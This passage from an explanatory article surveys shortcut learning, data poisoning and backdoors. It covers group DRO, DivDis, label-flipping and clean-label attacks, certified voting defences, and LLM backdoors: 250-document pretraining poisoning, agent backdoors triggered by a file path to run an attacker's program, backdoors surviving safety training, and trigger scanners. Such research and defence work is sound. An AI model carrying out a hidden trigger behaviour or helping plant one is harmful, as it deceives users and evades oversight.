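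group DRO rule = arg min<sub>*h*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> (1/*n*<sub>*g*</sub>) Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> ℓ(*h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of training examples in group *g* and ℓ is the loss. The background rule has an error of 100 per cent on its worst group and the animal rule has 8 per cent on its worst group, so group DRO selects the animal rule. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues' version keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Each example then affects the network in proportion to its group's weight.

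Memorising can defeat this method as well. A network that uses the background and memorises all 50 exceptions has a loss near zero in every group, so the formula has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a penalty on large parameters far stronger than usual or by stopping early. These are the accuracies on new pictures in the worst Waterbirds group:

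| Limit on memorising | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Limiting memorisation made ordinary training fail on the rare group. With the best settings for each method, group DRO reached 91.4 per cent and ordinary training 63.7 per cent, though group DRO's average accuracy was lower, at 93.5 per cent compared with 97.0. Showing the network equal numbers of examples from each group did nearly as well on Waterbirds, at 88.0 per cent. On MultiNLI, however, equal numbers did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did 11 points better than ordinary training.

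Group DRO needs someone to name the shortcut in advance and record it for every training example. It also needs some counterexamples. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the group "cows on sand" is empty and the method has no examples there to give more weight. Lee and colleagues found that group DRO did no better than guessing on the digit-and-vehicle task when the training data had no counterexamples.

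Wrong labels cause further trouble, because a cow on grass labelled "camel" goes into the group of camels on grass. If 5 per cent of the 1,000 photographs are mislabelled at random, about 47 of the 950 matching photographs will join the two small groups, alongside about 47 of the 50 real counterexamples. About half the labels in the groups that the method weights most heavily will then be wrong, although a 5 per cent error rate barely affects ordinary training.

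The mix of examples within a group can also change after training, and a network that has learned to recognise gulls on land may not recognise ducks there. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group and found that most existing methods became noticeably less accurate on their worst group. The paper's own method, which allows for changes within groups as well as between them, did better.

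### Asking a person where the rules disagree

A builder who doesn't know which shortcut a model might learn can train several models that fit the examples using different rules, then look for inputs on which they give different answers. For example, a single correctly labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to decide between a rule based on the animal and one based on the background.

Training the same network several times is a poor way to find both rules, because each copy tends to learn the same easy features. DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads, which each learn to fit the labelled examples. The builders also supply unlabelled pictures from the setting where they will use the system, and training pushes the heads' answers on those pictures towards statistical independence.

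Training the heads to give independent answers works better than training them simply to disagree, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to the background head still uses only the background. The method therefore penalises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, the mutual information between an animal head and a background head is zero. For two heads that always agree or always disagree on these pictures, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible value for two equally common answers. An optional further penalty prevents a head from giving every picture the same answer.

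The system then picks the pictures on which the heads differ most, a person labels them, and the builders keep the head that matches those labels most often. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples among the labelled pictures. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group, against 34.8 per cent for two separately trained networks. In their tests without labelled counterexamples, DivDis with four labels from a person beat two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128.

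The method needs unlabelled pictures in which cows and grass appear separately. Otherwise, a head that recognises cows and one that recognises grass will give the same answers. Photographs also offer many other possible shortcuts, such as lighting, camera angle and image quality. Two heads cannot cover them all, and neither may learn the intended rule. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender, DivDis reached only 55.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group. A rival method, JTT, reached 81.1 per cent when tuned with group labels and 40.6 per cent when tuned without them.

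In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) had set out a more ambitious goal, which they called inductive ambiguity identification. They wanted a system that notices when its training examples leave the answer open and asks a person only then. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* explains why ordinary questions about borderline cases may not achieve this. A system that identifies cows by the grass in the background would ask about patchy grass and learn more exactly how much grass a picture needs to count as a cow. It has to notice that a rule about the animals would also fit its training examples.

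Taylor and colleagues discuss a framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", in which the learner keeps every rule that is still plausible. It answers only when all of these rules agree, and otherwise asks for the label. If the labels are correct and the intended rule is among the candidates, each label it asks for eliminates at least one wrong rule. A learner with 1,000 candidates therefore asks at most 999 questions and never gives a wrong answer.

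For a neural network, the set of rules that fit the training examples is far too large to list, and some of them will disagree about almost any new input. Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules. The KWIK guarantee also fails if none of the candidate rules is correct, and a version designed for that case can need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features. DivDis compares only a few rules instead of the full set, but it gives up the guarantee, because those rules can all agree on a wrong answer, and then no one is asked for a label.

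## Poisoned training examples that move the decision boundary

An attacker can pick the faulty examples that change the learned rule most, and so needs far fewer of them than if they arose through carelessness or coincidence, which produce faulty examples regardless of their effect on the rule.

Suppose each input is a single number, and the classifier averages the training examples of each class and puts its boundary midway between the two averages. With 90 examples of class A at 0 and 100 of class B at 10, the boundary is at 5. Here is what ten faulty examples can do to it:

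| Change to the training set | Mean of A | Mean of B | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Relabel ten of the A examples as B | 0 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Add ten examples labelled A at 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Add ten examples labelled A at 50 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Add ten examples labelled A at 110 | 11 | 10 | 10.5, with the sides reversed |

A relabelled example stays at 0, so it can move the mean of B only a little. An added example can take any value the system accepts, and the farther away it is, the more it moves the mean. Ten added examples at 50 move the boundary about five times as far as ten relabelled ones. Ten at 110 move the mean of A past the mean of B, so the classifier assigns every genuine A example to class B.

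Averages are unusually easy to shift. A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would not move the boundary, because an example at 50 counts as one mistake, the same as an example at 11. But most practical algorithms use convex losses, under which a distant example strongly influences many real classifiers too.

### A limit for every learner

No algorithm can withstand every attacker, even if it ignores distant points. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a model proposed by Leslie Valiant. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability η that an adversary supplies it. The adversary knows the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far, and may choose both the input and the label. Kearns and Li proved that once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε. Guaranteeing an error below 5 per cent, for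 example, requires η to be below about 4.8 per cent.

Diochnos gives a version of the proof that needs only two inputs. Suppose 95 per cent of comments are the word "thanks" and the other 5 per cent are a slang word the builders don't know. Two candidate rules both accept "thanks", but one accepts the slang word and the other flags it. The wrong rule has an error of exactly 5 per cent, which is just too high.

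Whenever the adversary gets a turn, they submit the slang word with the wrong label. If they supply 5 of every 105 examples, or 4.8 per cent, the 105 contain on average 95 comments saying "thanks", five slang comments with the right label and five with the wrong one. The learner receives the slang word labelled "acceptable" as often as "abusive". It would receive the same mix if the other rule were correct, so more data and more computing power don't help. At higher noise rates, the adversary can use the extra turns to submit honest examples.

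This is a worst case that requires two plausible rules to differ on a specific share of inputs. Kearns and Li also showed that, with a finite set of candidate rules and enough examples, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements is safe if malicious noise stays below a quarter of the permitted error rate. If the permitted error is 5 per cent, the noise must stay below 1.25 per cent. The limit can be much lower for a learner that sees examples of only one category. If the correct rule is a list of required conditions on 21 yes-or-no attributes, such a learner can tolerate less than 0.25 per cent noise for the same permitted error.

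In this model, chance still decides when the adversary can act. In a stronger model, nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to replace, which Diochnos counts as poisoning. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the achievable error in both models.

### When the attacker can change only labels

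The adversary in the two-comment proof succeeds by making the slang word nearly twice as common in the training data as it is on the site. Someone who can change only labels cannot do that. With access to a random 4.8 per cent of examples, they could mislabel about one slang comment in 21, which would not be enough to outweigh the other 20.

The dishonest annotator described earlier is in this position and does no more harm than random noise at the same rate, a result Diochnos credits to Sloan. Each time the annotator leaves alone a label that random noise would have flipped, the correct rule's count of mistakes falls by one and any other rule's falls by at most one, so the correct rule's lead never shrinks.

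The protection disappears if the attacker can choose which labels to change, as in Diochnos's example of rules that count "yes" attributes. Suppose there are 100 attributes, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and 10,000 training examples. About 796 examples will have exactly 50 yeses and about 223 exactly 58. The attacker flips 399 labels in the first group and 112 in the second, or 5.1 per cent of the training set. The learned rule is then wrong on both groups, which make up 10.2 per cent of all inputs.

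A dishonest annotator with access to a random 5.1 per cent of the examples could flip only about 41 labels in the first group and 11 in the second, and the learned rule would stay the same. The small size of each group also helps the attacker, who can stop soon after reaching the damage they want.

Real inputs rarely fall into tidy groups, so an attacker has to work out which labels matter. In the early 2010s, Battista Biggio and colleagues studied label flipping, an attack that changes the labels of training examples, on support vector machines. A support vector machine places its boundary to leave a wide gap on either side, and only the examples in or beside that gap, called support vectors, determine the boundary's position. Flipping the label of an example far from the boundary creates a large error, while flipping one near the boundary changes which class the classifier favours in an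 uncertain region.

One defence is to simulate label poisoning while training the classifier. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) treats training as a game in which a simulated attacker flips the labels of the most influential support vectors and the classifier then learns from the result. This protects against the kinds of flipping that the builders simulated.

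Defenders would benefit from knowing in advance how many labels an attacker must change to alter the answer on a particular input. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that computing this number exactly is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, but they could efficiently compute upper and lower bounds for many public datasets. A bank could use such bounds to find loan decisions that depend on only a few labels.

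### Poison with the right label

Checking labels can miss clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the input slightly and leaves a label that a person would still agree with. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers rarely ask people whether they agree with the label. They usually limit how noticeable the change is, for example by replacing words in a text with synonyms, and assume that the label still fits.

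Poisoning attacks that move the decision boundary usually target one input. The attacker slightly alters a few training pictures so that learning to classify them correctly also makes the network more likely to misclassify a chosen test picture. Accuracy on everything else barely changes, so the attack is hard to notice.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested how often targeted poisoning works on CIFAR-10. They altered 1 per cent of the training pictures to try to make a network classify each of 100 aeroplane pictures as each of the nine other categories. The average success rate was about 79 per cent, but results varied widely. In 59 per cent of the 900 combinations of picture and category, the attack worked in all eight trials, and in 17 per cent it worked less than 40 per cent of the time.

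The researchers suspected that pictures near a decision boundary would be easier targets. To find such pictures, they trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and scored each picture by how often the networks classified it correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the aeroplanes with the highest scores and 94 per cent of the time on those with the lowest. Clean networks already misclassified some of the low-scoring pictures most of the time, so ordinary errors account for part of the difference.

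The gap depended on how much data the attacker could alter. These are the success rates for pictures of dogs:

| Share of training pictures altered | Number of pictures | Success on consistently recognised dogs | Success on inconsistently recognised dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | 66% |

A builder could use these scores to decide which inputs need extra checks, but they are only a rough guide. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between a picture's score and the success of the same attack was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, the pattern sometimes reversed. For one pair of categories, the attack succeeded 66 per cent of the time on the most consistently recognised pictures and 25 per cent on the least. The researchers blame this on having only 500 training pictures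 per category, which left the networks poorly trained.

These attackers also knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues note that attacks succeed far less often when the attacker has to develop them on a substitute model. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports that test conditions greatly affect measured success rates, but that attacks still work in many settings and stronger ones may follow.

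### Spam filters, Tay and Nightshade

Spam filters are vulnerable to poisoning because they learn from messages that strangers write and from labels that users supply by clicking. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a spammer can exploit this by filling junk messages with words that also appear in ordinary email. Although users correctly mark these messages as spam, the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam. It then becomes worse at separating the two kinds of mail, and if it blocks enough genuine messages, people may switch it off.

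Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but less clear case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system. But users could also tell Tay to repeat their words, which it could do without any change to a learned rule. The incident is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public system, though it does not establish how much their messages changed what Tay had learned.

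Some artists now poison their pictures to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. A tool called Nightshade slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it. If an image generator trains on enough altered pictures, it should start producing the wrong thing for a particular prompt, such as the name of an animal. Pictures of that animal are a small part of the training data, so there are relatively few unaltered ones to offset the altered ones. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, calls such attacks feasible in practice and suggests that they could encourage developers and the owners of pictures to negotiate licences.

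Nightshade may not do much harm to commercial generators. The attack works only if a developer collects enough altered pictures for the same prompt and the alterations survive any filtering and resizing before training. The developer can also fall back on pictures collected before the tool existed, or run the tool on clean pictures and train a detector on the results. The attack could work in an experiment but fail against a developer who takes these steps. The tool could still serve its purpose if the risk alone makes developers less willing to train on unlicensed pictures.

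### Removing outliers

The builders could defend against the ten examples at 50 by discarding anything labelled A that lies more than 15 from the median of class A, which is 0. The attacker can still place ten examples at 15, but they move the boundary only to 5.75. Moving it to 7.5 would take 45 examples at 15, compared with ten at 50, so the filter makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

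*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces the weakness of such filters to the assumption that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. An attacker can place poisoned examples close to clean ones, or close to each other so that none looks isolated. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks that evaded several common filters, including those that flag examples with distant neighbours or unusually high training loss. With poison equal to 3 per cent of the data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error on the Enron email dataset from 3 to 24 per cent, and a classifier's error on IMDB film reviews from 12 to 29 per cent. Many earlier attacks failed against the same filters, so a filter that stops known attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

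Builders can do better if they already have some examples they trust. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) develops a statistical test based on exchangeability, which means that shuffling a set of examples would not change its probability. Clean examples from the same source are exchangeable, and the paper proves that poisoned examples are not exchangeable with them. In its experiments, the test also detected subtle clean-label attacks. The test suits builders adding to a clean dataset, but someone who has just scraped a dataset from the internet may have no trusted examples.

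### Why some datasets resist

The same amount of poison harms some datasets much more than others. Suya and colleagues ran the best available attacks against undefended linear support vector machines, adding poisoned examples equal to 3 per cent of the clean data. They then looked for properties of the data that could explain the results, including two ratios based on the gap between the class averages, measured along the direction the classifier uses. One ratio compares this gap with the spread of examples within each class, and the other compares it with the range in which an attacker may place examples.

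| Dataset | Error before | Increase in points | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
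| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The example with two class means helps explain both ratios. If inputs can only lie between 0 and 10, ten added examples can move the boundary to 5.5 at most, but if the range extends to 110, they can reverse the classifier. For Enron, the allowed range is about 100 times the gap between the classes, compared with about four times for the 6s and 9s. The spread determines how many genuine examples a moving boundary crosses. A boundary at 7.5 misclassifies hardly any of the B examples if they all lie close to 10, but many if they are scattered from 5 to 15.

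A low error rate before an attack does not show that a classifier is safe. The classifier for census records got more than a fifth of them wrong before the attack, but the attack made it only slightly worse. Removing borderline messages from the Enron data cut the initial error to 0.2 per cent, yet the attacks did as much harm as before.

Filtering should help by shrinking the range open to the attacker, and Suya and colleagues tested this on Enron with two distance filters. The filters raised the gap between the classes from 0.01 to 0.11 of the allowed range, but the attack still increased the error from 3.2 to 28.8 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent without them. One likely reason is that the filters did not reduce the overlap between the classes, since the ratio of gap to spread stayed at 1.18. Features that separate the classes more clearly might help more, and the researchers suggest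 getting them from a network that someone else has trained on clean data.

The researchers claim only a correlation between these properties and resistance to poisoning, but two results suggest that the properties themselves affect resistance. First, they worked out the best possible attack on a simplified problem with one-dimensional, bell-shaped classes, and the same quantities determined its effect. Second, when they gradually changed one property of the 1s and 7s while holding the other fixed, vulnerability also changed gradually. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

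### Votes that a few examples cannot overturn

Filtering depends on guessing what poisoned examples look like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this by limiting how much any one example can affect the prediction. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The part an example belongs to must not depend on the other examples, so that adding one doesn't move others to different parts. Adding or deleting an example then affects only one classifier, so it changes at most one vote.

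Suppose 101 classifiers vote on a comment, 61 for "acceptable" and 40 for "abusive", a margin of 21. Every vote that changes sides reduces the margin by two. Ten poisoned examples can change at most ten votes, which leaves "acceptable" ahead by 51 to 50, so the prediction stays the same. An eleventh could reverse it. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whatever the poisoned examples look like and however much the attacker knows. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, which may fall in different parts of the training data and change two votes, so the same margin protects against only five alterations. The certificate does not guarantee that the original prediction was right.

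*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that such votes also protect against backdoors, if the trigger would not fool classifiers trained without poisoned data.

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Xu, Zhang and colleagues altered 500 training pictures in their CIFAR-10 attacks, or 50 in their smallest attack on dogs, so certificates for natural photographs cover far fewer changes than attackers make in experiments. Levine and Feizi's method needs many parts to get large margins, but more parts leave fewer examples for each classifier and make it less accurate.

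If the attacker can change only labels, each classifier can safely use every input in the training set, as long as it uses the labels from just one part. Levine and Feizi built a version that does this. *Improved Certified Defenses* gets larger certificates against general poisoning by using each example in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern. An added example can then affect several votes, but each classifier has more data to learn from.

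*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, where *n* is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to get a prediction right. A partition ensemble comes close to this limit. If it divides the data into *N*/*n* parts of *n* examples each, every part is just large enough to learn from, and an attacker has to spoil about half of them.

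Suya and colleagues note that *n* is usually unknown, and that the conjecture may be too pessimistic about attackers who can only add examples. If the conjecture is right, collecting more data raises the number of poisoned examples a system can tolerate, but the share stays at about 1/*n*. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, the system could tolerate about one poisoned example per thousand, however large the dataset. Raising that share would require a learner that needs fewer clean examples.

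## Backdoors that respond to a trigger

Suppose an attacker wants to get abusive comments past the newspaper's filter without anyone noticing a change. They post a few dozen abusive comments that all contain a made-up word, "quillap", and arrange for an annotator to label them "acceptable". A flexible filter can fit these examples by learning, in addition to the intended rule, to let through any comment that contains "quillap". This hidden second rule is a backdoor, and "quillap" is its trigger.

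Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The hidden rule changes the filter's answers only on comments that contain the trigger, so it can change the test error by at most the share of test comments that contain the trigger. If nobody else uses the trigger word, that share is zero. A shortcut such as the football club's name is easier to find, because the name also appears in ordinary comments. The builders would expose the backdoor only if they tested comments containing "quillap", which they have no reason to do.

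### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied users who pay someone else to train a network, or download a finished one, and check only its accuracy on held-back examples. In one experiment, the researchers added a bright pixel to the corner of some handwritten digits and labelled them as the next digit up. The resulting network misread 0.48 per cent of clean digits, compared with 0.50 per cent for an unpoisoned one. The poisoned network gave the attacker's answer for more than 99 per cent of digits with the added pixel.

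They did the same with American street signs, using a picture about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three networks, each with a different sticker, classified 90 to 94 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1 to 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for an unpoisoned network. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

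In one of the street-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. They then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user might after downloading it. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs and 61.6 per cent of signs with the sticker. The sticker reduced an unpoisoned network's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, so part of the backdoor had survived the retraining.

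The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole of training and could change labels freely, but neither is essential for planting a backdoor. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 ways to plant one with correctly labelled pictures.

### The same 250 documents at every size

During pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken mostly from the public web. The next token serves as the label, so an attacker only needs to get a web page into the training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, or 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

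Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead held the number of poisoned documents fixed at 100, 250 or 500. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 72 models trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

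The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents and at none with 100. These are the shares that 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, make up of the standard training sets:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

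The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 or 500 documents. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training for each model size, especially with 500 documents.

Fine-tuning, the later stage that turns such a model into an assistant, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

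Other fine-tuning studies found similar results over narrower ranges. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the threshold for a working backdoor was about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in one with 7 billion, so the larger model was easier to poison.

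### Why the number might stay constant

A plausible explanation, though the experiments do not establish it, is that clean data almost never contradict the hidden rule. Suppose a trigger appears in *k* poisoned documents, which continue with gibberish, and in *c* clean ones, which don't. If nothing else distinguishes the documents, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives gibberish a probability of

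*k* / (*k* + *c*)

For a made-up string, *c* is about zero and the probability is close to 1, however much clean text there is. If the attacker instead uses a common word that appears in one in every 10,000 clean documents, 250 poisoned documents give a probability of 250/350, or 71 per cent, in a collection of a million clean documents. In a collection of 100 million, the probability is 250/10,250, or 2.4 per cent. When poison has to outweigh clean examples, its effect therefore depends on its share of the collection, as in the attacks that move a decision boundary without a trigger.

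The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant when Souly and colleagues changed only the amount of data, both in the two smaller models and in fine-tuning. This counts against another explanation for the pretraining result, that larger models learn from fewer examples and this might happen to cancel the effect of the extra clean text. They also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success at making it switch from English to German depended mainly on how many poisoned examples it had processed. It made little difference whether they resumed from an early, middle or late point in Pythia's original training.

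Other results show that learning the rule depends on more than the number of contradictions. Models needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples behind each adjustment of the parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the rule. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, also mattered. When they lowered it by a factor of 16 in GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

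Clean data also had some effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and more clean training beforehand raised the number needed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. In one of its tests, a model trained on poisoned examples mixed with clean number sequences answered triggered prompts in German. A model trained with general instructions in place of all the number sequences never did. This suggests that clean data do more than contradict the trigger.

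"Near-constant" is also an approximation. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The formula is a rough guide, as it predicts that 32 to 37 poisoned examples are needed to reach the 80 per cent mark, while the actual runs needed 50 to 90. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

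### What survives further training

Clean training can weaken a backdoor without directly contradicting it. In Pythia, the backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. In Llama, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples reduced an early backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Training probably overwrites some of the parameters that carry the hidden rule, even when no example mentions the trigger.

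Examples that oppose the behaviour weaken it faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack's success below 30 per cent, and with Pythia a similar procedure brought it close to zero. But a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may not include the right examples. Souly and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and others, in which backdoors fine-tuned into Claude models survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

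The 250-document result showed that a model could learn a harmless behaviour in pretraining, but not that a harmful one would reach users. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one could in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using small agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then put each model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

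| Parameters | Trigger already in the user's request | Trigger planted in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the shares of prompts on which a model issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts after all the clean training, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The trigger in the user's request was a company's name in a file path, and it also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned data. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

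The backdoor therefore survived, but it took far more than 250 documents. A rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 2,500 documents, the trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in the one 4-billion-parameter model tested. With 50,000, it worked on 0.8 per cent, so chance differences between runs are probably as large as the effect at these rates. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as datasets grow. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from models far smaller than commercial ones.

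### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender who can't rely on further training can look for the backdoor in the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's parameters but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out suspicious strings. It then checks whether each string draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. The search is easier because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

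According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms. In a public library where one model in 1,000 is poisoned, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean flagging about 11 clean models for every poisoned one caught.

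Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Triggers based on meaning are especially hard to recover from memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one had anything to do with it.

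*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method tried about 24,000 tokens in turn and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put it on the list, and a defender would have to include it by luck or by searching the whole vocabulary. Trying every ordered pair from a list of that size would mean testing 576 million candidates. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They found other strings that broke the model's safeguards, which is useful but does not show that anyone poisoned the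 model.

Some methods inspect a model's parameters without running it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method failed on all 16 backdoors that an attacker had trained to evade the scan, and the evasion did not make those backdoors less effective. Filters for poisoned training data are also vulnerable to attackers who adapt to evade them.

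Defenders can also leave the backdoor in place and watch for the trigger while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) screens prompts to models with adapters. In a test with 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones, it rejected 98.5 per cent of the triggered prompts, but also 3.4 per cent of the clean ones, or about one in 29. Recognising a trigger doesn't necessarily provide a way to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that, in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the internal features that detect a trigger are often separate from those that carry out the response, although switching off some of the response features suppressed the backdoor.

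A defender can check an agent's actions instead of its prompts. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do, running its commands in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky ones. These precautions don't depend on knowing the trigger, which matters when the trigger is an ordinary file path that the user needs. They help less against a backdoor whose harm is in the text itself, such as a subtle flaw in a program the model writes.

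## Inputs chosen to fool a trained classifier

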